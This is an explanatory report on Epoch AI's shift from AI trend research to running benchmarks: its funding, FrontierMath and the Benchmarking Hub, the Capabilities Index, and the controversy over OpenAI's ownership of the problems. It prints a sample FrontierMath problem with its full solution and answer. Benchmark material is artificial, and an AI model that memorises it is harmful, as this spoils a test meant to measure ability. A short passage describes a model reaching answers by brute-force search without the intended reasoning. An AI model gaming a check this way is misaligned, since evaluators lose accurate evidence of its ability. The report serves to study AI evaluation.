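# Epoch AI's expansion from trend research into running benchmarks, 2024–25

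## Why Epoch AI began testing models, and what it spent

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on artificial intelligence (AI) and studies how quickly it is advancing. For its first two and a half years, it mostly measured the computing power, data and money that go into AI. In November 2024 it also began measuring how well AI models perform. That month it released FrontierMath, a test of original and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and opened the AI Benchmarking Hub, a public database of test results for AI models.

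According to *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI's page about its history, volunteers started the work in 2021 by gathering information on hundreds of machine-learning models. Seven people turned the project into an organisation in April 2022: Jaime Sevilla (its director), Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. They set out to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, by which they meant AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* lists 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time posts, and a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

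The founders' best-known early paper is an example of a trend study. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) presented a dataset of 123 milestone systems and the training compute of each, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The paper divided the history of the field, based on the growth of compute over time, into a period before deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), a deep learning era and an era of large-scale models. It argued that compute could serve as a measurable proxy for progress, since other researchers had found that models tend to become more capable as they grow. Later work followed the same pattern. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report*, for instance, included the finding that the computing speed of graphics processors, the chips on which developers train most AI models, had doubled every 2.3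 years.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, however, and nobody can tell from it alone which problems a model will solve. The same 2023 report includes evidence that developers could improve a model after its main training run by as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute would have done, and that the extra work usually took less than a tenth of the original computation. They could get a similar gain by using more computation while the model was answering. This became much more important in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it replies. Training methods also improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) later estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach a given level of capability with roughly a sixth of the compute needed a year earlier.

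Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a benchmark of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology. An evaluation is one run of a model on a benchmark under stated settings.

Before 2024, Epoch used benchmark scores mainly as data to analyse. In 2023 it added scores to its database of models and published a study which found that extrapolating from compute was a promising way to forecast benchmark scores. Its plans for 2024 included a model of economic growth, research into the drivers of AI and a larger database, but no new benchmark or programme of evaluations, so Epoch probably decided during 2024 to run tests.

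### The reasons Epoch gave

Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*, published around the end of that year, described benchmarks of reasoning as "close to saturation" and often contaminated. A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score so high that it no longer separates them, and contaminated when a model has already seen the problems or answers, typically in its training data. Epoch expected FrontierMath to avoid both because its problems were very hard and almost all of them were private. This is a good argument for writing a new benchmark, but it does less to explain the Hub, which opened with two existing public tests subject to the same concerns. These were GPQA Diamond and the hardest questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students.

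Epoch AI (2024) gave a different reason for the Hub when announcing it on 27 November: the AI community often relied on laboratories' own claims about their models. The Hub would offer independent, standardised evaluations instead. A company that reports its own results has an interest in them and chooses the test conditions. Epoch has its own ties to the industry, however. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, and in 2025 xAI and Google DeepMind paid Epoch to evaluate their models' mathematical abilities. Epoch's stated policy is to ask, before taking on a partner, whether it will keep full editorial control over anything it publishes.

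The broadest claim in the 2024 report was that the trend in benchmark results is "the most important leading indicator of AI impact". A leading indicator changes before the thing it predicts, as building permits do before house completions. Epoch offered no evidence for ranking benchmarks above other indicators, and its later language was more cautious. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) called benchmark evaluations straightforward "yet also ephemeral" measures of capability, and said that tracking data-centre construction also provided early signals.

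Perhaps the most persuasive reason, and one few other organisations could have given, was that Epoch already had estimates of how much compute had gone into hundreds of models. If it also ran the tests, both Epoch and its users could study how scores rise with compute. Epoch promised this in its November 2024 announcement. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), published that February, describes how staff linked each evaluation to the model's release date, its developer and, in some cases, its estimated training compute.

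In *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), Epoch AI's director, Sevilla, wrote that the main criterion for taking on a benchmark is whether it will improve the public's understanding of where AI is heading. Sevilla thought a hard mathematics test met this criterion because it would clarify how far AI could solve novel and difficult reasoning problems.

Money may have mattered as well. A user of the discussion forum LessWrong, flying buttress, suspected that Epoch would not have worked on FrontierMath without OpenAI's funding. Epoch's plans for 2024 did not include benchmarks, which fits that suspicion but does not prove it. Epoch also opened the Hub in the same month, and its public list of clients shows no commission for it.

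### Budget and grants

In 2024 Epoch raised $7 million from donors and collaborators, spent $3 million and hired 10 people. It then set out to raise $10 million over two years, partly to expand the Hub and develop new benchmarks. It planned to recruit a research engineer and several researchers for benchmarking, along with a data lead and other staff. If the fundraising went well, it hoped to have 27 full-time employees by the end of 2025.

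Epoch raised $10.3 million in 2025 and spent $5 million. It reported 21 full-time staff for the year, six fewer than it had hoped for, but a lack of donations is unlikely to explain the staffing shortfall.

Most of this money came without instructions. Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which covers donations of $70,000 or more, separates general support from grants for a stated purpose. The entries that bear most on the question are these:

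| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $4,132,488 | General support |
| January 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
| March 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
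| April 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $8,500,000 | General support |
| December 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Not stated | Pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems |
| March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $22,732,096 | General support |

(The date of the $4.1 million grant is uncertain. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025), a page from the foundation that lists the award, has February 2025 and describes the money as two years of support.)

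In 2025, then, donors gave $270,000 in stated amounts specifically for benchmarks, against $9.5 million in general support. It would be wrong to read the first figure as the benchmarking budget. Epoch could spend general support on benchmarks if it wished, and several companies paid it for benchmark work in sums that it does not list. Coefficient Giving also gave $600,000 in July 2026 for a "compute budget", which might cover the running of tests or something else entirely. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 impact report divides spending by programme. **No published figure gives benchmarking's share of what Epoch spent.**

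Running benchmarks is expensive. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the $200,000 for the pilot through the grantmaking platform Manifund. The grant's page, Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, lists what the pilot would pay for: fees for access to AI models, people to label data, a software engineer and part of some researchers' salaries. Aschenbrenner noted there that Epoch had other funding, though not for this project, and called benchmarking "especially expensive". Salaries are a large part of the cost. In its job advertisement *Engineering Lead, Benchmarking*, Epoch AI called benchmarking "a core part of our work" and offered between $200,000 and $300,000 a year.

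### A rough guess at the cost of FrontierMath

Epoch has not published the cost of FrontierMath either. The figure in circulation comes from flying buttress, who used two Epoch job advertisements to estimate in January 2025 that it cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The estimate is the sum of the project lead's pay, a fee for each problem and the wages of full-time contractors, multiplied by an allowance for overheads such as tax.

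| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project lead | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Number of problems | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fee per problem | $300 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Contractors, at $2,000 a month for three months | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Overheads | None | 30% | 50% |
| Total | $400,000 | about $860,000 | about $2.2 million |

The commenter rounded the last two totals to $900,000 and $2 million.

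The estimate's arithmetic is correct, but its inputs are doubtful. One of the two advertisements appears to be Epoch AI's *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, which matches the estimate's salary of $200,000 a year, seven-month term and target of about 1,000 problems. But Epoch described FrontierMath in that advertisement as a "separate but related" project. The 1,000 problems were to range from school competitions to graduate level, whereas FrontierMath's base set had 300 problems at first and was meant to be much harder. Using 300 problems in the same formula lowers the range to between about $190,000 and $1.1 million. However, experts take longer to write and check research-level problems, so the fee for each one may well have been higher than the advertised rates. The formula also leaves out the cost of Epoch's permanent staff and of running models.

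In its appeal for funds at the end of 2024, Epoch said its typical project cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and gave new benchmarks as an example of its "major initiatives". If FrontierMath was typical, that would place it towards the upper end of the range, so a total in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars seems plausible, but this is a guess. Epoch set aside $10,000 in prizes and guaranteed each participant $150 for a contest, announced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, to find out how well people do on the problems.

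### Whether benchmarks displaced trend research

Without a breakdown of spending, Epoch's output is the best available test of whether benchmarking displaced trend research. If it had, Epoch would probably have produced less trend research in 2025, the first full year of benchmarking.

Epoch launched four new data explorers (interactive databases on its website), twice as many as in 2024, and published 38 data insights (short analyses built around a single graph), 2.7 times as many. Reports and papers fell by 30%, to 14. Epoch had counted 19 research outputs in 2023 and 20 major releases in 2024, short of the 24 to 30 it had hoped for that year. The categories differ somewhat from year to year, so the comparison is loose, but the longer publications do seem to have declined.

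Epoch may have published fewer long papers because of its benchmarking work, or because it deliberately changed format. At the end of 2024 it announced that it would move from occasional data releases to weekly ones, and in 2025 it put out 40 issues of its newsletter, ten times as many as in 2024. Staff may simply have shifted their time from long papers to shorter pieces on the same subjects. Epoch's total spending rose by about $2 million, so it did not have to cut the old work to pay for the new.

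Departures are the other likely reason that Epoch had 21 staff rather than the 27 it had hoped for, although Epoch itself has not explained the gap. In April 2025 Besiroglu, by then associate director, announced Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, were part of the venture. Barnett had already left Epoch, and Besiroglu and Erdil intended to stay for about another month. Sevilla's account in June put the total at four, Besiroglu "and three other employees", but did not name the three. Losing four people was serious for an organisation of this size, and would cover most of the gap.

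The departures hurt both trend research and benchmarking. Besiroglu and Erdil had written *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress*, one of the trend papers that established Epoch's reputation. The senior mathematician sought in the 2024 advertisement would also have reported to Besiroglu. The departures may explain some of the drop in long reports after the spring of 2025, so the drop is not clear evidence that benchmarks took researchers away from trends.

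Some of the new work was itself trend research. The *Rosetta Stone* study, which Google DeepMind funded, introduced a way to place models on a common scale even when they had taken different tests, and used that scale to measure the speed of AI progress. In October 2025, Epoch used the same method to build its Capabilities Index, a composite score that draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. The index helped Epoch identify a possible acceleration in AI capabilities around April 2024, which data on chips could not have shown.

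Epoch's plans for 2026 also suggest that it was adding benchmarks to its trend research, not replacing it. Epoch described data as the "backbone" of its work and promised to extend its coverage of data centres, AI companies and chip sales. Benchmarks were a second priority. Epoch was developing one made of unsolved mathematical problems and, with the research organisation METR, another made of long software projects. It was also seeking a sponsor for three short studies in its older line of trend research, on the cost of running models, the supply of training data and the spread of AI use. The largest purpose-specific grant on its list, $2.74 million in March 2026, was for tracking data centres.

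## How FrontierMath and the Benchmarking Hub work

### One FrontierMath problem, from author to score

Mathematicians write each FrontierMath problem to fit a set of rules, which Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) described in *FrontierMath*, the launch announcement of 8 November 2024. A problem must be new and unpublished, so that it cannot have been in any model's training data. A computer must be able to check the answer, which can be a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. The chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics must be less than 1%.

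Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, a page of samples with full solutions, has one problem from each fifth of the difficulty range. The middle one, "Prime field continuous extensions", concerns a sequence that begins 0, 1, 2, 3 and then continues by this rule:

aₙ = 198130309625 aₙ₋₁ + 354973292077 aₙ₋₂ − 427761277677 aₙ₋₃ + 370639957 aₙ₋₄

The task is to find the smallest prime p that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 and for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the p-adic integers. These form a number system that contains the ordinary integers and in which two numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference. Continuity roughly means that terms whose positions in the sequence are close in this sense must also have close values.

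The solution starts from the fact that each term is a weighted sum of the nth powers of four fixed numbers, the roots of a polynomial whose coefficients come from the rule. If all four roots are equivalent to 1 when one ignores multiples of p, then p-adic versions of the logarithm and exponential extend those powers to every p-adic integer. This narrows down p in two ways:

- The product of the roots is −370639957. It must also be equivalent to 1, so p must divide 370639958, which is 2 × 13 × 1453 × 9811.
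- The sum of the roots is 198130309625. It must be equivalent to 4, so p must divide 198130309621, which is 37 × 673 × 811 × 9811.

Only 9811 appears in both lists. It leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, and all four roots are equivalent to 1 for this prime. The rest of the published solution is an argument that the extension is impossible for primes where the roots are not all equivalent to 1, so the answer is 9811.

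This answer is short for FrontierMath, but it still meets the rule on guessing. About 200 primes below 10,000 leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, so even someone who knew the answer had at most four digits would have roughly a 0.5% chance of guessing it. Another sample problem, about a degree-19 polynomial, has a 25-digit answer.

A model can also avoid the mathematics by searching for the answer. It could assume without proof that the roots had to be equivalent to 1, then write a short program to try one prime after another, without showing that the other primes fail. Epoch asks reviewers to look for shortcuts, but a test that checks only final answers cannot rule them all out. A correct answer is better evidence that a model found the main idea than that it could have written the proof.

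Before Epoch accepts a problem, other mathematicians check that it is correct and unambiguous, and rate its difficulty. For the launch, Epoch also had a random sample reviewed a second time and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. It compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images. The estimate was far too low. An audit in 2026 found errors in 42% of the problems. Even the easiest of the published sample problems had mistakes in its code and solution, which Epoch corrected after three readers pointed them out.

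The model then has to solve the problem inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its prompt and tools and enforces limits. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which covers the current version, includes the full prompt. The prompt specifies the type of answer required, and the model can reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It can use up to one million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, but the scaffold forces it to answer if it reaches 660,000.

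The model answers by submitting a small Python function called `answer()`, which in this example only has to return 9811. A script runs the function and compares the result with the stored solution. The model gets 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't or if it submits nothing. It gets no partial credit for a good method.

### The launch results and the tiers

More than 60 mathematicians helped create FrontierMath's problems, among them professors, Fields medallists and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Epoch tested six models on the problems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models could write and run code, but none solved more than 2% of the problems. The top models already scored above 90% on two older mathematics benchmarks, GSM-8K and MATH.

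Fields Medalist Terence Tao called the problems "extremely challenging". He expected that in the near term, without a real expert in the area, almost the only way to solve them would be to combine a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, with AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields Medalist, wrote that they "looked like things I had no idea how to solve" and put them at a different level from International Mathematical Olympiad problems, though the ones he saw were outside his field. Both had seen only some of the research-level problems, so their remarks are weak evidence of how hard the easier problems are.

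Epoch sorts FrontierMath's base set into Tiers 1 to 3, which range from roughly the level of a hard student olympiad to research mathematics. At launch, it described the set only as "hundreds" of problems and promised more. The base set grew to 300 problems, all of which OpenAI commissioned and owns, and in 2025 Epoch added 50 exceptionally difficult ones as Tier 4. In June 2026, it removed a few problems from each group when it corrected errors found in an audit.

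| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Removed in June 2026 | 5 | 7 |
| Current problems | 295 | 43 |
| Of these, public | 10 | 2 |
| Of these, private | 285 | 41 |

Unless it states otherwise, Epoch reports scores on the private problems. Tier 4 is so small that each problem is worth more than two percentage points. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4, so it missed about one problem. FrontierMath had gone from nearly impossible to saturated in about two years.

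### The Benchmarking Hub

The Hub was a broader project, meant to cover many benchmarks and as many models as possible. For its launch on 27 November 2024, Epoch AI chose GPQA Diamond and the hardest MATH questions, known as MATH Level 5, because they were convenient to run, not yet saturated and popular with researchers. MATH Level 5 was a doubtful choice because it may already have been close to saturation. Less than three weeks earlier, Epoch had reported scores above 90% on MATH, and it later described Level 5 as reaching saturation too. Epoch later added Mock AIME, a harder set of competition problems, then FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in software projects.

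Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results, which reduces the effect of luck. It leaves each model's temperature (a setting for how random its output is) at the developer's default and asks the model to reason before it answers. A model gets no credit unless it gives its choice in the form "Answer:" followed by a letter. Because of this rule, three older models scored between 13% and 15%, below the roughly 25% they would have got by picking letters at random.

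In February 2025 Epoch AI rebuilt the system behind the Hub around Inspect, an open-source library from the UK government for running evaluations. For each question, the new system stores the prompt, the model's response and the score. Readers can view these records online after solving a CAPTCHA, which is meant to stop bots from copying the questions into training datasets. Epoch also published code for its tests. The public code may differ slightly from what Epoch ran, but Epoch internally records the exact version used for each evaluation.

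Epoch also released a Python tool for querying the results together with its database of models. After the rebuild, Epoch could add many new models on the day they came out.

The Hub does not publish all its records. Those for MATH Level 5 have stayed offline because of copyright discussions. Outsiders can check Epoch's work least on FrontierMath, which Epoch wrote itself. They can see models' work only on ten public problems, since publishing the rest would spoil the test.

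Epoch later added results from outside sources, mainly official leaderboards. It favours rigorous, widely cited benchmarks that measure economically valuable work and would be too expensive for Epoch to run. This gave the Hub much wider coverage, but Epoch knows less about how others produced those scores, and different models may have run in different scaffolds. Epoch labels each result with its source.

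### Whether independent evaluations were needed

The Hub was meant to check laboratories' own claims. Epoch AI later tested how far readers could trust those claims by comparing the GPQA Diamond scores that eight developers reported with its own scores. For each developer, it used the best model on which it had run the benchmark.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Standard error | z |
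|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

(Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company endorsed.)

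The standard error measures how much Epoch's score might vary by chance, and z is the gap between the two scores divided by that error. For GPT-5, the gap is 85.7 − 84.5 = 1.2 points, so z is 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.55. By convention, a gap is statistically significant only if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as GPT-5's about 59% of the time. None of the eight gaps is significant, and Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

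The comparison rules out gross exaggeration for these models but could easily miss small exaggerations. Given the standard errors, a developer would have to inflate a score by roughly four to six points for the comparison to detect it. Six of the eight reported scores are higher than Epoch's, though that could be chance. Epoch acknowledged that the results might not apply to other models or benchmarks, since it had tested only one model per developer on a single benchmark. An error in Epoch's method could also have gone unnoticed.

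The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was outside the comparison, shows why this matters. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. The difference is statistically significant, with a z of about 3.3. Epoch attributed it to different test settings but could not identify which ones, because people who run benchmarks often do not publish their prompts and temperatures. Epoch found an even larger gap, in percentage points, when it tested OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath.

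Independent evaluations were needed, but there is stronger evidence that they were needed to make testing consistent than to check developers' honesty. Developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond were mostly believable, but readers could not tell from developers' reports alone whether two models had been tested under the same conditions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Running more tests did not solve saturation. Epoch AI has found that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so none can track progress for long. A benchmark can also be too hard to distinguish between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 was substantially more capable. At the other extreme, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

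Epoch built its Capabilities Index (ECI), the composite score it released in October 2025, to get around both limits. The index borrows from item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

Here C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When they are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

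| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models more sharply near its own difficulty level, but it also saturates sooner. Under the same equation, a model with an ECI of 174 should score over 99% on ARC-AGI and about 91% on WeirdML.

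Epoch estimates C, D and α together by finding the values that best match models' actual scores. This works because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be linked by a third that shares a benchmark with each. The *Rosetta Stone* study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. It found the best fit by least squares, which minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Epoch now uses a Bayesian method that also gives a range of plausible values for each model.

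The fit alone does not determine the scale, because adding 10 points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. A model's score can shift slightly when Epoch adds new data, even if that model's results have not changed. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the test results.

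In the *Rosetta Stone* study, Ho and colleagues assumed that a single number can describe a model's ability. They chose this assumption for its simplicity and acknowledged that one number cannot describe ability cleanly. It has decent support as an approximation. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For benchmarks on different kinds of subject, it was still 0.68. But the exceptions can matter to anyone choosing a model for a particular job. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra first overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

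The index also depends on the evaluations it uses. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only their best ones, so Epoch AI relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit that bias. If a developer has tuned a model to do well on popular benchmarks, the index will still overstate the model's ability.

According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without extended reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 that November. The record rose by about 12 points in five months, roughly twice the earlier pace, though refitting may account for a little of the difference.

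A record score is still weak evidence that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

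## What OpenAI paid for, what it could see, and who was told

OpenAI owns FrontierMath's base set and has most of the solutions. Epoch did not mention OpenAI's role when it released the benchmark in November 2024. Six weeks later, on the day OpenAI announced a record score, Epoch thanked the company for its support. Epoch did not explain who owned the problems and who could see them until January 2025, after a contractor complained in public.

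### The agreement

Most of what outsiders know about the contract comes from Epoch's own descriptions. The fullest is Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a statement from around 23 January 2025. The last term in the table below comes from a comment by Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, which Meyer (2025) quoted in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

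| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them |
| Access | OpenAI gets every problem statement, and every solution except those to 50 problems |
| Testing | Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results |
| Sharing | Epoch may not give the problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission |
| Publicity | Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly |
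| Training | OpenAI promised, but only verbally, not to train models on the material |

The 50 problems form the holdout set, meant to let Epoch test OpenAI's models on problems whose solutions the company has never had. Epoch chose them at random, according to a conflict-of-interest statement now in Besiroglu and colleagues' launch announcement. They should therefore be about as hard as the rest, so a model that does much worse on them than on the others would arouse suspicion.

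The agreement bound Epoch more tightly than OpenAI. Epoch needs written permission to share any problem, but OpenAI made only an unwritten promise not to train on them. Several people on LessWrong urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. A FrontierMath contributor replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it and developers often train on test material without noticing. Another commenter answered that breaking a written promise would at least carry more legal risk if a whistleblower came forward. The promise also covered only training, so it did not clearly stop OpenAI from using the problems to compare versions of a model during development.

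Epoch approached several potential funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. Epoch has not disclosed how much OpenAI paid. Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former chief executive of GitHub, had already funded a pilot. Someone who advised on the pilot wrote on LessWrong that they had recommended research-level problems instead of the olympiad-level ones the team had been concentrating on. Friedman is not on Epoch's current lists of funders and clients, perhaps because the sum was too small. The funder list starts at $70,000, and the client list may omit work worth less than $30,000.

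Epoch gave a precise account of OpenAI's access in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, from 2026. These figures exclude the public problems and predate the corrections of June 2026:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Statements OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| Solutions only Epoch has | 53 | 20 |

OpenAI had 82% of the private solutions in the base set and 58% of those in Tier 4. It had every problem statement in the base set, but neither the statements nor the solutions for 20 of the Tier 4 problems.

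### How the arrangement became public

The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or work on them in common online tools. But according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post of 19 January 2025, Epoch paid them without clearly telling them who was funding the project or who would have access to their work.

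Epoch posted its paper on FrontierMath on 7 November 2024 and announced the benchmark the next day. Neither the paper nor the announcement mentioned OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that it said had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch revised its paper that day to thank OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The revision appeared about seven hours before OpenAI's broadcast announcing o3. Readers could not tell from that sentence whether the support was money, advice or free use of OpenAI's models, or that OpenAI owned the problems.

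In January a contractor using the name meemi wrote on LessWrong that Epoch had not actively told contributors about OpenAI's funding, even on 20 December. Meemi believed that some of the paper's named authors had not known about it. Meemi also thought most people had assumed that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test.

Besiroglu replied with an apology by 19 January, writing that OpenAI did have a large fraction of the problems and solutions and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, confirmed on Reddit that OpenAI had the dataset and had used it to run its own tests of o3. A few days later, Epoch published a longer statement that set out the ownership terms.

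### Where Epoch's accounts differ

Epoch gave somewhat different explanations of why contributors were uninformed. In the apology, Besiroglu put much of the blame on the contract, which had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data. A few days later, Epoch AI wrote that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work. Both can be true if the contract kept only OpenAI's identity and its access confidential. Epoch could then have told every contributor that an unnamed AI company was paying, which would have been enough for some of them to refuse or ask questions. It is less clear whether Epoch could have added that this company would receive the problems.

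The contract also cannot explain why contributors were still learning of OpenAI's role from other people a month after 20 December, when Epoch already had permission to name the company. Meemi suggested, fairly charitably, that the staff who recruited mathematicians might not have attended the meetings with OpenAI, and that those who knew the terms might not have thought about how contributors would feel. Others on LessWrong suspected that Epoch had a reason to keep quiet, since some mathematicians would have turned the work down. No public evidence settles which explanation is right, but the month of silence suggests that Epoch's own choices or carelessness were at least part of the cause.

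Epoch has also given two versions of what it told people who asked. Besiroglu wrote in January that Epoch had told some mathematicians it had funding from an AI laboratory, but had not named the laboratory. In June 2025 Epoch AI's director, Sevilla, wrote that Epoch had disclosed "the OpenAI funding relationship" only to contributors who explicitly asked, which suggests that those contributors heard the name. Sevilla may have been summarising loosely, or some contributors may have asked after 20 December. Besiroglu's version is more specific and was written sooner after the events, so it is probably the more reliable account of what Epoch said while mathematicians were still writing the first problems.

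The accounts of the holdout set conflicted. Besiroglu's apology suggested that Epoch already had a set OpenAI had not seen and could use it to verify results independently. At about the same time, Glazer wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch's later statement supported Glazer, since Epoch was then "finalizing" the 50 problems. It also showed that "unseen" was too strong, because OpenAI would receive the problems but not their solutions. As meemi pointed out, the accounts of the funding differed too. On 20 December Besiroglu had described the holdout set as independently funded, but Epoch now wrote that OpenAI had commissioned those problems and would own them.

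So when OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch had no finished holdout set with which to check it.

### Whether contributors could consent

Meemi's main complaint was that people deciding whether to work on a benchmark should know if their work might help a company build more capable AI. Meemi was sure that some would have declined if they had known. A smaller complaint was that many people will work for less if they think the client is a nonprofit funded mostly by philanthropy than if they know it is OpenAI.

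Epoch did not contest the main complaint. Besiroglu wrote that openness with contributors should have been a non-negotiable part of the deal. The best defence came from a contributor, who commented on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* that the project obviously had an industry sponsor from the beginning, and that OpenAI was an easy guess. This person had drafted an email withdrawing from the project because of its possible effect on AI safety, but decided not to send it and was later glad to have stayed. The comment also supports meemi's case, because it shows that at least one contributor nearly left over a sponsor whose identity they had to guess, and others may not have guessed at all.

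### Whether OpenAI gained a development tool

Many critics worried less that OpenAI would train on the answers than that it would use the benchmark to improve its methods. AI researchers try many changes to a model and keep those that work, so they need a test hard enough to reveal small improvements. If Epoch had kept the problems and tested only finished models, OpenAI would have received only occasional scores. With its own copy, OpenAI could test small experimental models and partly trained ones whenever it liked. The written solutions might also help it check a "process reward model", which grades each step of another model's reasoning.

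This bothered some contributors and readers who wanted to reduce the risks from advanced AI. They had seen FrontierMath as a way to tell when models were becoming dangerously capable. If OpenAI could use it to make faster progress, the contributors' work might bring that danger closer, and OpenAI's competitors would not have the same tool.

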